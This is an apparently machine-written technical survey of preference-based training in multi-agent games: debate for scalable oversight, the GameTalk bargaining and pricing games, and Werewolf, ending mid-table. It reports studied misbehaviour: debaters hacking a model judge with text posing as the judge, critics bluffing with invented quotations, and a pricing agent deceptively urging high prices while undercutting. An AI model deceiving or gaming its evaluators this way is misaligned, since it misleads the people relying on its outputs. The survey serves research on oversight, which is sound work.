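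Arnesen and colleagues implemented the idea using preference pairs built from estimated message values. An earlier attempt, which Radhakrishnan described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning on single-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues report that it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

### The task, the debaters and the judge

The questions come from the hard part of QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on short stories that run to over 10,000 tokens (word-pieces). One debater defends the correct answer, and the other defends the wrong answer that human annotators marked as the most tempting. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the speeches. Software marks each quotation in the speeches as genuine or invalid. Withholding the story simulates a judge who lacks expertise.

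The two debaters each speak twice, writing at the same time in each turn. In the first turn, a debater's information state consists of the story, the question and the two positions. In the second turn, it also includes both opening speeches. The judge then reads all four speeches and gives a probability for each answer.

Each debater's reward is the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. The game only works with individual rewards because the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, so a joint reward would give every speech the same value and leave nothing to learn from.

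The debaters are copies of a version of Llama 3 8B that can take in a whole story. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned it to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also needed training. It was overconfident when asked for probabilities, and it agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, although such advocates are right only half the time. Fine-tuning it on human verdicts for 1,611 transcripts, none of them from the debaters it would later judge, largely corrected its overconfidence.

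### Branching the speeches

To build the pairs, the trainers choose one side of a debate as the target and let it write two speeches whenever its turn comes:

1. The target writes two openings and the opponent writes one. This gives two versions of the first turn, which share the opponent's opening.
2. In each version, the target writes two second speeches and the opponent again writes one. There are now four complete debates.
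3. The judge scores all four.
4. Each second speech takes the score of the one debate it appears in. Each opening takes the average of the two debates that grew from it.

Suppose the judge's confidence in the target's answer is 0.70 and 0.60 in the two debates that follow the first opening, and 0.50 and 0.30 in the two that follow the second. The openings are worth the averages, 0.65 and 0.40, and form one pair. The second speeches form two more pairs, 0.70 against 0.60 and 0.50 against 0.30. The speech that scored 0.60 is rejected in its pair even though it scored higher than both second speeches on the other branch, because those answered a different prompt and are not compared with it.

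Each question goes through this procedure twice, once with each side as the target. The 1,252 training questions therefore yield 7,512 pairs in each round of training.

These estimates rest on few rollouts, two for an opening and one for a second speech. Both speeches in a pair also face the same simultaneous speech from the opponent, which the target could not see when it wrote. The label records which of the two did better against that speech, and a different opposing speech might have reversed the order. Sharing the opponent's speech does ensure that neither candidate loses merely by meeting a stronger opponent. The judge's graded confidence also gives more information than a win or loss alone.

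Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of training. For the second, they sampled new debates from the first round's model, added the new pairs to the old ones, and trained again from the supervised model. In half of the final data, the value of a speech therefore reflects how it fared against the debater from before preference training.

### The loss and the choice of reward scale

The loss is the soft-label version of DPO from the worked example with one more term:

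$$L=L_{\text{soft}}-\alpha\log\pi(m_w\mid s)$$

Here $L_{\text{soft}}$ is the soft-label loss and $m_w$ is the speech with the higher value. (The paper prints the last term as $+\alpha\pi(m_w)$, which would lower the probability of the better speech if minimised. Its text describes the ordinary supervised loss shown here.)

With the paper's setting of $\gamma=7$, the soft-label formula gives the three example pairs labels of 0.85, 0.67 and 0.80. The paper sets $\beta$ to 0.5. Suppose training with these settings ran to completion on exact values, without the last term. If one speech raised the judge's confidence by 10 points more than its rival, its probability relative to the rival's would then grow about fourfold.

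The last term, weighted by $\alpha=0.005$, raises the probability of the better speech, so training is less likely to fit the labels by lowering the probability of both speeches.

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a very similar loss, reward-aware preference optimisation, which Nvidia developed at the same time for single replies scored by a reward model. The experiments by Sun and colleagues on hard and soft labels belong to that line of work.

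Debate trainers also have to decide what counts as an equal gain in confidence. If the reward is the confidence itself, moving the judge from 10% to 20% is worth as much as moving it from 70% to 80%. On a logarithmic scale, 10% to 20% is worth as much as 40% to 80%. Log-odds give the most weight to the extremes, so that going from 90% to 99% is worth slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. Arnesen and colleagues trained a model for one round on each scale, with $\gamma$ adjusted to give the preferred speeches the same total weight. They also trained one with ordinary DPO, which uses hard labels. The table gives the win rates of two of these models:

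| Reward | Against the supervised model | Against ordinary DPO | Against the model trained on plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of confidence | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Log-odds of confidence | 76% | 71% | 42% |

Plain confidence performed best, and Arnesen and colleagues used it afterward. All three soft-label models beat ordinary DPO, whereas Sun and colleagues found hard labels slightly better on single replies. A plausible reason for the difference is that one or two rollouts often misrank nearly equal speeches, and hard labels give those pairs full weight.

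### Debate against consultancy

After both rounds, the fully trained model beat the supervised model in 82.5% of debates. To test whether the training also made the judge more accurate, Arnesen and colleagues had each model debate a copy of itself on 433 new questions. The judge picked the correct answer 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained model than with the supervised one. The gain is small but well beyond sampling error. It occurred even though the reward didn't use the correct answer and the debaters spent half their training defending wrong ones.

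Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single player argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Consultancy is a simplified version of ordinary training on human feedback, where an evaluator sees a model's output without any counterargument. They trained consultants with the same modified DPO. Over training, the judge went from accepting the consultant's answer 36% of the time to about half the time, but its accuracy showed no clear trend.

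Part of debate's advantage is simply that the judge hears both sides. Two consultants can provide that as well, if each defends one of the answers. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, with a separate verdict on each | 72% |
| Two consultants in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

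Showing the judge both sides together accounts for 7 points of the 9-point gap between a single consultant and a debate. The other 2 could come from the debaters' chance to answer each other or from what they learned in training. A second experiment separates these explanations with one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply. The judge therefore reads the same kind of transcript as with two consultants, and only the training reward differs. Consultants were rewarded according to the judge's confidence after reading their speech alone, while debaters were rewarded according to its confidence after reading their speech beside an opposing one.

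At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both kinds of model. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultant. This is the paper's best evidence that having an opponent changes what a player learns.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the supervised model, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the consultant's figure is noisy. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first. The debaters' skills also carried over to a judge they had not trained against. Their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98 with those under the original judge. The correlation for the consultants was 0.51, so they seem to have learned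 what worked on one particular judge.

### Why opposed interests help

Suppose the judge's log-odds in favour of answer A are

$$(e_A+t_A)-(e_B+t_B)$$

where $e$ is the strength of the evidence each side presents and $t$ is the effect of tricks that work equally well for true and false answers, such as a confident tone. If both debaters learn the same tricks, $t_A$ and $t_B$ cancel and the evidence decides. A lone consultant has no opponent whose tricks could offset its own.

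In this simple model, each debater still has a reason to use tricks, which do less damage only because the opponent can use them too. The tricks cancel out only if both sides have equal opportunities. Arnesen and colleagues provided these by giving both debaters the same number of turns, having them write at the same time and letting them read the same story.

The original proposal gave a different reason to expect debate to work: each side would expose the other's errors. There is little sign of that here, since the judge was as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, and only two-turn debates allow replies.

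The result comes from only one reading test, with 8-billion-parameter debaters and a model as judge. The debaters' advantage was access to a text, and an advantage in reasoning might work differently. The judge was also much less accurate on the harder questions, where the supervised debater would have chosen to defend the wrong answer. It was right after 65.7% of debates on those questions and 82.5% of debates on the rest. Training helped on both groups.

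The experiment measured the judge's accuracy. Higher accuracy does not imply that the debaters were more truthful, because a debater with the wrong answer still had to defend it.

### Later experiments with trained debaters

In later experiments, the first player chooses its own answer and a critic attacks it. These experiments use reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so they do not directly replicate the 2024 result. They support the finding that an opponent helps, but they have not reproduced the rise in the judge's accuracy.

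*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The model plays both the solver and the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the solver's answer is correct. Apart from penalties for format and length, the solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

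Their sampling resembles the branching of speeches, but each game branches at only one randomly chosen turn. The model plays up to that turn once, writes several responses there, and completes the game once after each. Only those responses contribute to the update. The number of endings stays the same as turns are added, whereas it would double with each added turn if the game branched at every turn of the target.

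Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with peaks of 72.6% for the solver alone and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The judge's verdicts also remained reliable for much longer with a critic but, unlike in the reading debates, did not become more accurate.

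Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than with single solutions. Comparing solutions does little to protect the judge from exploitation when neither solution points out what is wrong with the other.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every game, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed without such limits. They accept that the critic may lie, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer. They worry more that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

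*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe form of the same weakness. The debaters were Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The solver became more accurate than a consultant trained with the same judge, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

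The solver may have kept improving because its training compared each solution's reward with the average reward for the same problem. An attack that lowers every solution's reward by the same amount does not change that comparison. Wells and colleagues ran only one random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

In both games the critic writes after reading the solution, but the solver has no equivalent chance to attack a rival answer. Their tricks may therefore not cancel out as they can between two debaters with equal roles. Letting the solver reply to the critic may restore some balance. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Adding a solver reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more stable and the solver more accurate, but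 it brought no advantage with the normal judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also found no benefit from replies, but it tested debaters without training them. A critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely repeating them.

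Researchers disagree on whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each, then favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic often made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because selection can only pick from what a model already writes, while a solver in training can discover over thousands of games what a fixed critic overlooks.

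Another experiment on QuALITY, the test that Arnesen and colleagues used, clearly failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover to split a claim into smaller ones and an estimator to give each a probability. The prover, trained with GRPO, earned rewards for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged. The estimator learned from the verdicts of a stronger model. The players settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but their models had only 1 billion parameters. The game also differs too much from an ordinary debate to overturn the 2024 result.

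It is unclear how far these results apply to human judges, because models judged all the trained debaters in these experiments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using untrained debaters and little-known topics in science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single consultant did not help. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

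## GameTalk: comparing training methods in three conversation games

In debate, a judge decides the payoff and can make mistakes. Games whose rules fix the payoffs let researchers compare training methods without that problem. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) compared DPO, GRPO and STaR on three such games, in which the players talk as well as act. The trained player was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and its opponent was a frozen copy of the same model. DPO did best in two of the three games, though the reason for its lead is less clear than the paper suggests.

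### The games

In rock-paper-scissors, the players chat and then choose their moves. A win scores 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. A player who chooses at random scores 1 on average whatever the opponent does, so a higher average requires predicting or influencing the opponent's move.

The price competition, which economists call a Bertrand game, lasts five rounds. In each round, both players send a message and set a price. The player with the lower price makes all the sales, and if the prices are equal, the players split them. In one instance of the game, a jar of face cream costs 70 dollars to make and customers buy $(300-p)/0.2$ jars at price $p$. The most profitable price is 185 dollars, which brings in 66,125 dollars a round. If both players charge that, each gets half, but a player who drops to 184 while the other stays at 185 gets 66,120. The paper measures normalised earnings, a player's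 profit divided by the most that a seller without competition could make, so full cooperation gives each player 0.5.

In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller exchange offers, each naming a number of units and a price per unit. The second unit is worth half as much to the buyer as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Only the buyer knows what the first unit is worth, and only the seller knows the production cost. If the first pair of hiking boots is worth 250 dollars to the buyer and each pair costs 40 dollars to make, an equal division of the gains would be six pairs at about 71 dollars each, which leaves each side 186 dollars better off. The measure is bargaining power, which is 0.5 for a balanced deal and 1 when the trained player takes the entire gain.

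### From one conversation to many pairs

For DPO and GRPO, the software plays a game up to one of the trained player's turns, copies the conversation eight times and has the player respond in each copy. All eight games then continue to the end. This resembles the branching of speeches in debate, but each response gets only one rollout. Only the responses written at the turn where the game was copied contribute to the update.

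Each response includes the player's reasoning, which the opponent never sees. In the price competition and the bargaining game, it also includes a message and either a price or an offer. A preference pair therefore compares reasoning, messages and moves together.

GRPO can use a group of eight as it stands, while ordinary DPO takes two responses at a time. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues set out three ways to bridge the gap:

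- **All pairs.** Every two responses with different final rewards form a preference pair. Eight different rewards give 28 pairs.
- **Full rankings.** The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by picking the best response from the whole group, then the best of those left, and so on. If several responses tie, the loss averages over all the orders that the rewards allow.
- **Rankings with ties.** The model may pick several joint winners at once. The strength of a set of winners is the geometric mean of its members' strengths, and the set competes with every other set that could have come first.

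With $\hat r_i=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for response $i$, the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking $1,2,\dots,k$ is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{\hat r_j}}{\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{\hat r_i}}$$

The loss is its negative logarithm, which for two responses is the ordinary DPO loss.

If four continuations of rock-paper-scissors end in two wins, a draw and a loss, the first method forms five pairs, leaving out the pair made of the two wins. The second averages over two rankings, each with a different win in first place. The third uses a single ranking in which the two wins tie for first.

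Conchello Vendrell and colleagues did not run the third version, because bonuses in their reward made exact ties unlikely. The first two performed about equally well, and the DPO results below use all pairs. All three versions use only the order of the rewards, as hard labels do.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) runs several complete games and keeps those with the highest rewards. It then trains the model, without comparisons, to imitate every turn the player took in those games.

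### Rewarding influence over the opponent

The trained player's own payoff is only part of its individual reward. To help the player learn, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues first looked for bonuses based on three signals of strategic skill. To compute these signals, they stopped the conversation and queried both models for the probability of each possible move.

Internal state evaluation measures how well the trained player predicts its opponent. It is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the opponent's real move probabilities and the predicted ones, so a perfect prediction scores 0. State-relative performance measures how good the player's choice would be if its prediction were right, from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. Leverage opportunity is the highest average payoff any strategy could earn against the opponent's real probabilities. It rises when the player persuades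 the opponent to play in a way that can be exploited.

Suppose the opponent will play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The trained player predicts paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, so it plays scissors. The prediction scores −0.17. Scissors is the best reply to that prediction, so the player's state-relative performance is 1. The leverage opportunity is 1.25, which the player could have earned on average with paper. Scissors earns 0.75 on average, the least of the three moves.

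When the probabilities are exact, the leverage opportunity is an upper limit on the average payoff, and a theorem in the paper uses the other two signals to set a lower limit. The measured signals are less accurate because the models state their probabilities without the private reasoning that precedes a real move. In the main rock-paper-scissors experiment, the GRPO model earned 1.63 on average, above its measured leverage opportunity of 1.51.

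The test of bonuses used GRPO throughout, on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the trained player may not play paper and the opponent doesn't know this. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues report these results:

| Reward in training | Wins | Average payoff | Prediction | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 0.61 | −0.77 | 1.18 |
| Game payoff only | 42% | 1.10 | −0.81 | 1.15 |
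| Payoff and prediction bonus | 21% | 0.76 | −0.71 | 1.22 |
| Payoff and leverage bonus | 56% | 1.40 | −0.85 | 1.50 |
| Payoff, leverage and naturalness bonuses | 57% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 1.55 |

Adding a bonus for accurate prediction improved prediction but halved the win rate compared with training on the game payoff alone. This is plausibly because the bonus competes with the payoff. A response that gets the opponent to reveal its plan earns the bonus even if the player then makes the wrong move.

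The leverage bonus worked much better, but it led to curt messages. In one game the trained player's entire message was the word "rock". The opponent mistook this for the actual move, played paper and lost to scissors. The naturalness bonus, which a language model awards for messages that sound like human conversation, was meant to correct the curtness. The main experiment uses both bonuses.

A model can win often against this opponent without any skill in conversation. In another GRPO run on the same game, without bonuses, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues cut the penalty for moving away from the reference model to a hundredth of its usual size. The model played scissors every time, largely ignored the dialogue, and won 58% of its games.

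### Results of the main comparison

| Training | Rock-paper-scissors wins | Normalised earnings in price competition | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO, all pairs | 71% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

DPO led most clearly in the price competition, where its normalised earnings were twice those of GRPO. Its lead in bargaining was smaller, and GRPO scored higher there on a measure that compares the player's payoff with the opponent's (2.10 versus 1.15). In rock-paper-scissors, the two were too close to rank. STaR helped in that game but left the buyer in bargaining slightly weaker than before training.

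The paper gives no error bars. The untrained model's results in rock-paper-scissors match 10 wins, 13 draws and 9 losses in 32 games, the size of one evaluation batch. A win rate based on 32 games has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

Both players also performed poorly before training. In the price competition, the untrained model had negative earnings, which means it sold below cost. As a buyer, it had an average reward of −334, while refusing every deal would have given it 0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding bad deals, which takes less skill than persuasion.

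The frozen seller was no better. In a sample game with the DPO-trained buyer, it first offered ten pairs of hiking boots at 30 dollars each, 10 dollars below its cost, and finally accepted 8.33 dollars each for fifteen pairs. The buyer gained about 705 dollars and the seller lost 475. The bargaining power formula assumes that both sides gain from a deal, so no value between 0 and 1 describes this deal.

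### Why DPO did better in two games

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suggest that DPO had the richer learning signal because its loss compares responses directly. GRPO first reduces each response to a single score relative to the group's average, which may lose some nuance.

The algebra doesn't support this. Let $r_i$ be the reward of response $i$, and let $g_i$ be the change to the model's weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of that response. Leaving aside GRPO's limits on the size of an update, its update for a group of $k$ responses is proportional to the left-hand side of

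$$\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

The right-hand side is a sum over pairs, and each term moves the model towards the better response and away from the worse one. All-pairs DPO adds up the same differences $g_i-g_j$, but it weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently ranks it, while GRPO weights each pair by the difference in reward. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, make this connection for answers that are either right or wrong, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a version for whole multi-turn trajectories.

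Wu and colleagues also ran GRPO with groups of two responses, where the group average is a very poor estimate of the expected reward. Compared with groups of sixteen, this setup used an eighth of the rollouts and kept 98.1% of the performance, which suggests that the contrast between good and bad responses matters more than a precise average.

If direct comparison gave DPO a general advantage, DPO should also beat GRPO in other tasks. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling new responses at every training step. On a mathematics test, DPO scored 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. In following instructions, DPO led on most measures, by 83.1% to 75.2% on one, but GRPO led on another by 54.3 to 50.4. Training DPO on every pair of a right and a wrong mathematics answer, instead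 of one random pair, did not substantially change its results. None of these tasks had an opponent, so the two methods could still differ in games.

The same experiments may explain why DPO did well here but lowered the fine-tuned model's scores in the work of Horst and colleagues. DPO reached 83.1% with new responses but only 53.2% on the same measure with responses collected before training. The GameTalk pairs came from forks played during training, while Horst and colleagues took theirs from stored transcripts.

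The way each method weights responses is a more plausible explanation for DPO's lead. Suppose four responses in the price competition earn 0, 10, 20 and 210 thousand dollars. Their average is 60 thousand, so GRPO lowers the probability of the first three and raises only that of the last. All-pairs DPO starts by weighting every pair equally. The response that earned 20 thousand beats two of the other three, so DPO raises its probability too. One exceptional game therefore has less influence under DPO on what the model learns from the others, which matters when each response has only a single rollout.

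Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, tested a similar idea within GRPO by replacing the rewards with evenly spaced ranks, which is how all-pairs DPO weights the responses at its first step. On summarisation and chat, this produced better text than ordinary GRPO at most stages of training. Choi and colleagues argue that a learned reward model ranks responses more reliably than it scores them. Exact game payoffs do not have this problem. Part of the gain may also come from larger updates, since in groups of eight the ranks make the average squared weight on a response 1.7 times GRPO's.

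The choice of $\beta$, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model, could also have favoured DPO. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for all the methods, but its effect differs between them. In GRPO it directly penalises distance from the reference model, while in DPO it only slows the drift away from that model if the hard labels all agree, as in the seller's game. When they reduced GRPO's $\beta$ to 0.01 and then 0.001 in the restricted rock-paper-scissors game, the average payoff rose from 1.10 to 1.20 and then 1.30. They did not try this in the other two games, where a lower $\beta$ might have narrowed the gap with DPO.

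GameTalk attributes STaR's weak results to learning only from good examples, which could make it settle on the first successful pattern it finds. But STaR also imitates every turn of a chosen game, good or bad, while the other methods train on one response per fork, and the experiment did not test these two differences separately.

### Urging high prices while undercutting

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues conclude from transcripts that the DPO player learned to deceive in the price competition. It argued for high, cooperative prices and then charged less.

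GameTalk's sample game has two players setting prices for face cream over five rounds. The trained player called 135 dollars fair and 145 reasonable, and at the end it asked what would happen if both charged 130. In that same turn it set its own price at 112. Its prices ranged from 110 to 124 and the opponent's from 135 to 150, so the opponent sold nothing in any round. The trained player made about 215,000 dollars, or 65% of the maximum, compared with 50% for perfect cooperation. But across all the test games it averaged 44%, less than it would have earned with full cooperation.

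Two parts of the reward favour this behaviour whatever the training method. Under individual reward, a player gains from a high opposing price because it leaves more room to undercut, and the opponent's lost sales do not reduce the player's reward. The leverage bonus also rewards the trained player for talking the opponent's price up, even before it has undercut anyone, because the best reply to a higher price is worth more. Against an opponent who is certain to charge 145, the best reply is 144, worth 57,720 dollars. Against one who is certain to charge 185, it is 184, worth 66,120 dollars. The bonus had a weight of 10, which made it a substantial part of the reward.

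DPO, GRPO and STaR trained on the same reward, so their results are partly comparable. DPO raised the leverage opportunity in this game from about 10,100 to 13,700, while GRPO reached only 10,400 and STaR stayed at the untrained level. The DPO player apparently left its opponent easier to exploit. These results suggest only that, with these settings, the DPO player learned the rewarded strategy more thoroughly than the other two. They give no reason to think that preference pairs favour deception under a different reward.

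GRPO-trained players also sent misleading messages. In a sample game of the restricted rock-paper-scissors, one wrote "lets play Rock", the opponent stuck with paper, and the player won with scissors. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues call this a feint. But when the player wrote the message, its private reasoning ended with a plan to play rock, based on the false premise that rock ties with paper. It switched to scissors only after the opponent had committed to paper. Training can reinforce a successful misleading message even if the model never planned to mislead.

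The price competition has a similar problem, because each response contains both a message and a price. If a response wins its comparisons because of its well-chosen price, training also reinforces the friendly message, whether or not it influenced anyone. Comparing different messages sent with the same price would show how much the message contributes.

Separating the effect of DPO from the effect of the reward would require two DPO runs, one trained on the player's payoff without the leverage bonus and the other on the sum of both sellers' payoffs. The summed reward would give a seller no gain from taking a sale from the other, but it would also encourage both to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

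### One trained side and a fixed opponent

A frozen opponent makes the methods easier to compare because they all face the same player throughout. It also lets strategies succeed that a learning opponent, like the buyer in the seller's game, might defeat. In the price competition, the frozen model found out after every round that the other player had undercut it, but in the sample game it still charged 145 dollars in the last two rounds.

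Conchello Vendrell and colleagues tested the trained players against the model they had trained against. *IB-RL* (2026) reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning against a frozen opponent perform much worse against new opponents than they did in training. The signals in GameTalk give some reason to expect the same of its players. As the DPO player's earnings rose in the price competition, its predictions of the opponent worsened from −1.43 to −1.65. It may have learned what works on one particular model instead of how to judge an opponent.

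The experiments also cover only part of each game. The trained player always moved second, and in bargaining it was always the buyer, because the untrained seller had an advantage in early tests. Training both sides at once might change the strategies as well as the scores. The trained models never played against people, so it is unknown whether undercutting would still work against someone who remembers being undercut. An attempt to repeat the work with an 8-billion-parameter model failed because the researchers' single graphics card ran out of memory.

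## Werewolf: preferences taken from a solved, simplified game

Most players in Werewolf, a party game also known as Mafia, don't know who is on their own side, whereas each player in GameTalk knows who its opponent is. Researchers have trained language models on Werewolf with two kinds of preference label, neither of which needs a separate rollout for every message. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduce Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), which simplifies the game until an algorithm can solve it, then uses the solution to rank statements for DPO. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) label each statement as desirable or unacceptable, without pairs or a solver.

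### The rules, and why the game is hard

LSPO uses a seven-player version of Werewolf. Two players are werewolves and know each other. The village side has a Seer, a Doctor and three plain villagers, who each know only their own role. At night the werewolves pick a victim, the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player from the werewolves' attack. In the morning everyone hears who died. The survivors then speak once each, in a fixed order, and vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game without revealing its role. The village wins when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win when they make up half of the remaining players.

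Killing and voting are choices from a short list, but a speech can be any text. A speech's value depends on roles the speaker cannot see and on how much the other players believe it. The main reward is 300 points for every player on the winning side and a loss of 300 for every player on the losing side, so it does not show whose speeches contributed to the result. Players also receive smaller individual rewards and penalties, such as 5 points for each round survived, a loss of 10 for being voted out, and a gain or loss of 20 for a villager's correct or incorrect vote.

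*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu et al., 2024) reports that language models that haven't been fine-tuned also favour some actions because of a bias inherited from their training data. The paper shows this with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors that adds Spock and lizard. The best strategy is to play each move a fifth of the time, but a prompted model mostly played rock, paper and scissors.

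### Turning speeches into strategies

LSPO starts with self-play, in which a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters plays all the roles in 1,000 games. At each speaking turn, the model is told to write three strategically different candidate statements, and the software plays one at random.

An embedding model then converts every statement into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, uses these numbers to sort the werewolves' statements into three groups and every other role's into two. Each group counts as one strategy. In the first round of training, the werewolves hid their role or claimed to be villagers in one group of statements, and claimed to be the Seer or the Doctor in a smaller group. In the third group, they revealed their role by mistake.

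Replacing each speech with the group it belongs to makes the game finite, while night actions and votes stay unchanged. A player's state is a list of numbers recording its role, its night actions, past votes and the strategies that earlier speakers used. The appendix's itemised list leaves out the earlier strategies, presumably by oversight, because without them a speech could not affect anyone's vote. The solver does not need to generate text, so it can play far more games than would be practical with a language model.

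The solver is a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, the family of poker algorithms mentioned earlier. It uses a neural network for each role to estimate regret. Even the simplified game is too large to search completely, so the solver plays whole games, looks a few moves ahead from points along the way, and samples the rest.

The preference pairs come from recorded statements. For each speaking turn, the record contains three candidate statements and the speaker's prompt, which includes only what that player knew. The software ranks the candidates by the regret of the groups they belong to, and DPO then trains the language model on the ranking. All three candidates respond to the same information state, so the normalising term cancels, as DPO requires. Two candidates from the same group have the same regret, so comparing them gives no preference.

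The updated model plays another 1,000 games, each role gets one more group, and the solver starts again. By the third round the werewolves have five strategies.

### Regret in numbers

An action's regret is how much better a player would have done by always choosing that action instead of its current mix of actions. The algorithm adds up each action's regret over many rounds. In the next round, it plays each action in proportion to its total, leaving out actions with a negative total.

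Suppose a werewolf can pose as a villager, pose as the Seer or admit the truth, and in the first round it does each a third of the time. In this invented example, its side wins 30% of games when it poses as a villager, 60% when it poses as the Seer and none when it admits the truth, an average of 30%. Each option's regret is its win rate minus that average, which gives 0, +30 and −30 percentage points. Only the Seer claim has a positive total regret, so the werewolf makes it every time in the second round. But the village is learning too, and no longer trusts players who claim to be the Seer.

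| Round | Mix (villager / Seer / admit) | Chance of winning after each | Average | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 30% / 60% / 0% | 30% | 0 / +30 / −30 |
| 2 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 50% / 20% / 0% | 20% | +30 / +30 / −50 |
| 3 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 45% / 35% / 0% | 40% | +35 / +25 / −90 |

In the fourth round, the werewolf poses as a villager 58% of the time (35 out of 60) and as the Seer 42%.

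In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these mixes approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This guarantee does not apply to Werewolf, which has seven players who know different things. Xu and colleagues call their solution near-optimal, but they did not measure how much an opponent could exploit it in Werewolf.

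Converting regrets into DPO labels also discards how often each claim should be made. After the third round, posing as a villager has the higher total regret, so every pair that compares it with a Seer claim gets the same label. The solver assigns the Seer claim a probability of 42%, but hard labels push the model towards a single claim, as in the seller's game. The model may still learn to vary its claims, because Xu and colleagues limit this drift by training for only two passes over the data in each round, and because the regrets differ between situations.

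### Does lower or higher regret win?

Xu and colleagues write that a statement with *lower* regret is preferred, but their formula implies the opposite. It subtracts the value of the current mix from the value of an action, so better actions build up higher regret. The appendix defines regret the same way and has players choose actions in proportion to their positive regret. In the example above, preferring low regret would train the werewolf to admit its role, since that option has a total of −90.

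The sentence is most likely a slip in wording, because in everyday use less regret is better. The results also fit the formula. Statements in which werewolves gave themselves away formed a separate group in the first round and had disappeared by the later ones, whereas reversed labels should have made them more common. Anyone who rebuilds the method should mark the candidate with the higher regret as the better one.

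### Results

Xu and colleagues tested the model from each round in 100 games per side against the model from the third round:

| Round | Wins as werewolves | Wins as the village | Werewolves correctly identified by the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 18% | 59% |
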